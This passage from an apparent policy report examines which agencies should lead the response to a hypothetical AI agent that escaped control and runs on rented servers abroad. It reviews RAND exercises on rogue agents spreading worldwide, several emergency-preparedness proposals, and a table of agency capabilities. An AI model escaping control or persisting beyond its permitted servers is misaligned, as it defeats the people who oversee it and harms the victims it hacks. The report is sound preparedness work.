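Once the Indian server is off, someone has to decide whether the agent is gone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses, and argues that officials who relax containment before removing the threat are back where they started. In the hypothetical case, the FBI could close its investigation and CAISSI could finish testing its copy, but neither would be responsible for confirming that no other server was running the agent. Hosting companies that had blocked the agent's accounts wouldn't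 know when it was safe to lift the blocks.

The choice of who holds the operator to account depends on who it turns out to be.

- If a criminal was using the agent on purpose, the Justice Department could prosecute, and this would no longer count as a control incident.
- If a developer had lost track of a test, the FTC and state attorneys general could investigate, though the developer might not have had to report the incident under any state's law, because nobody was hurt.
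- If a small firm had neglected an agent it had adapted, its victims could sue for negligence, but the firm might not have enough money to compensate them.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, said of companies whose AI products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). This rule is hard to apply to the small firm's agent because the agent is partly the developer's product. If investigators never found the operator, nobody would answer for the harm.

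CISA could publish a technical warning for hosting companies, and CAISI could explain how the model behaved, but neither has to publish a full account of the incident. The Dutch and Indian authorities might release their own findings, and the American, Dutch and Indian accounts could easily conflict.

### Whom researchers would put in charge

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the closest published test of a case like this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. They were told about a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it and were spreading worldwide.

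The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but thought they would need China's help quickly if a rogue agent was responsible, and that preparing for both at once would be very difficult. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Those steps would also suit the hypothetical case here. Participants wanted to shut down selected systems but thought the government was poor at doing so, and they recognised that the government would depend on network owners for information. They also wanted a private channel for talking to China about rogue agents, which Washington has since announced in some form.

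RAND's exercises are good evidence about what the government lacks, but weaker evidence about who should lead, because RAND put the White House in charge from the start. By RAND's count, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts and only 17 were current or former officials, though the fourth exercise consisted entirely of officials. The scenario was also far more serious than an agent running on three rented servers, which the president's top advisers would be unlikely to meet about.

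In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND team (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. In their main recommendations, they call for better coordination among developers, AI safety institutes and government departments, but don't put any of them in charge. In the hypothetical case, that could leave all of them waiting for someone else to declare an emergency.

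Several proposals favour the White House. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the Office of Science and Technology Policy lead the national response to AI agents, because it can bring together agencies as different as NIST, CISA and the Pentagon's research arm. That makes it a sensible choice for coordinating policy and standards, which the brief mostly focuses on. But the office is poorly suited to running an emergency, since it has no investigators and can't give orders to a hosting company. After reports about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked the White House for a national security strategy on frontier AI and better information sharing between agencies and companies, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.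 Such a strategy could name a lead body in advance, but someone would still have to decide which one.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes placing auditors inside AI companies and creating emergency response units in government. The auditors would be very useful if the agent came from a large developer, because they could check the developer's records on the first day. They would not help if the operator were a small firm using a downloaded model.

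Gruetzemacher would vary the response by cause. For accidents, he wants automatic "circuit-breakers" that companies and regulators set up beforehand, like the rules that pause trading on a stock exchange. If an AI system is deliberately working against people, he wants a planned series of stronger measures that national security officials would authorise. The distinction makes sense, but responders may not know which kind of incident they have until the best time to act has passed. His framework is also meant for catastrophes, although the hypothetical case needs one of its mildest measures, isolating a particular system.

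The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). In the hypothetical case, such powers matter as much as the choice of leader, because even the best-informed official may only be able to request action. China has at least included AI security incidents in its national emergency plan of February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

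MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to use tabletop exercises to find gaps in how organisations handle AI incidents. A small incident with no known operator would be a good scenario, because it would test whether agencies can agree on a leader when the damage is too minor for the White House to step in.

### The candidates compared

The table applies to the hypothetical case and to existing bodies. "Able with help" means a body could do much of the task but would need someone else's evidence, experts or legal authority.

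| Candidate | Receive reports | Find the cause | Stop the agent | Help victims | Hold those responsible to account | Publish lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Able with help: few victims would know to call it | Able with help: needs a copy of the agent | Unable | Unable | Unable | Able |
| CISA | Able | Able with help: needs model experts | Unable: its orders bind only federal agencies | Able with help: can repair systems but not recover money | Unable | Able |
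| FBI | Able | Able with help: can get evidence but needs CAISSI to study the model | Able with help: needs a judge, and foreign police abroad | Able with help: needs banks to freeze transfers | Able with help: needs prosecutors and proof of a crime | Able with help: needs CISA and CAISSI for technical advice |
| NSA and Cyber Command | Able with help: hear from developers more than victims | Able with help: can look for a foreign operator | Unable: no clear authority in any of the three countries | Unable | Unable | Able with help: much of what they know is secret |
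| Super Intelligence Force | Able with help: has no known duty desk | Unable | Unable: can press a company but not compel it | Unable | Unable: would rely on its members' agencies | Able with help: needs facts from other agencies |
| Financial regulators | Able with help: hear mainly from firms they supervise | Unable | Unable: can restrict a bank but not a hosting company | Able with help: can press banks to help customers | Able with help: only if a firm they supervise is at fault | Able with help: see only the payments |
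| FTC | Able | Able with help: can demand documents but needs model experts | Able with help: needs a court and evidence of a violation | Able with help: can warn consumers, but refunds may need a court | Able: once someone finds the operator | Able |
| EU AI Office | Able with help: hears mainly from model providers | Able with help: someone must first identify the model | Unable: can restrict a model's sale but not shut down a rented server | Unable | Able with help: can fine a model's provider but not every operator | Able |
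| US state offices | Able | Unable | Unable | Able with help: some can coordinate local aid | Able with help: most need the state attorney general | Able with help: depend on what developers report |
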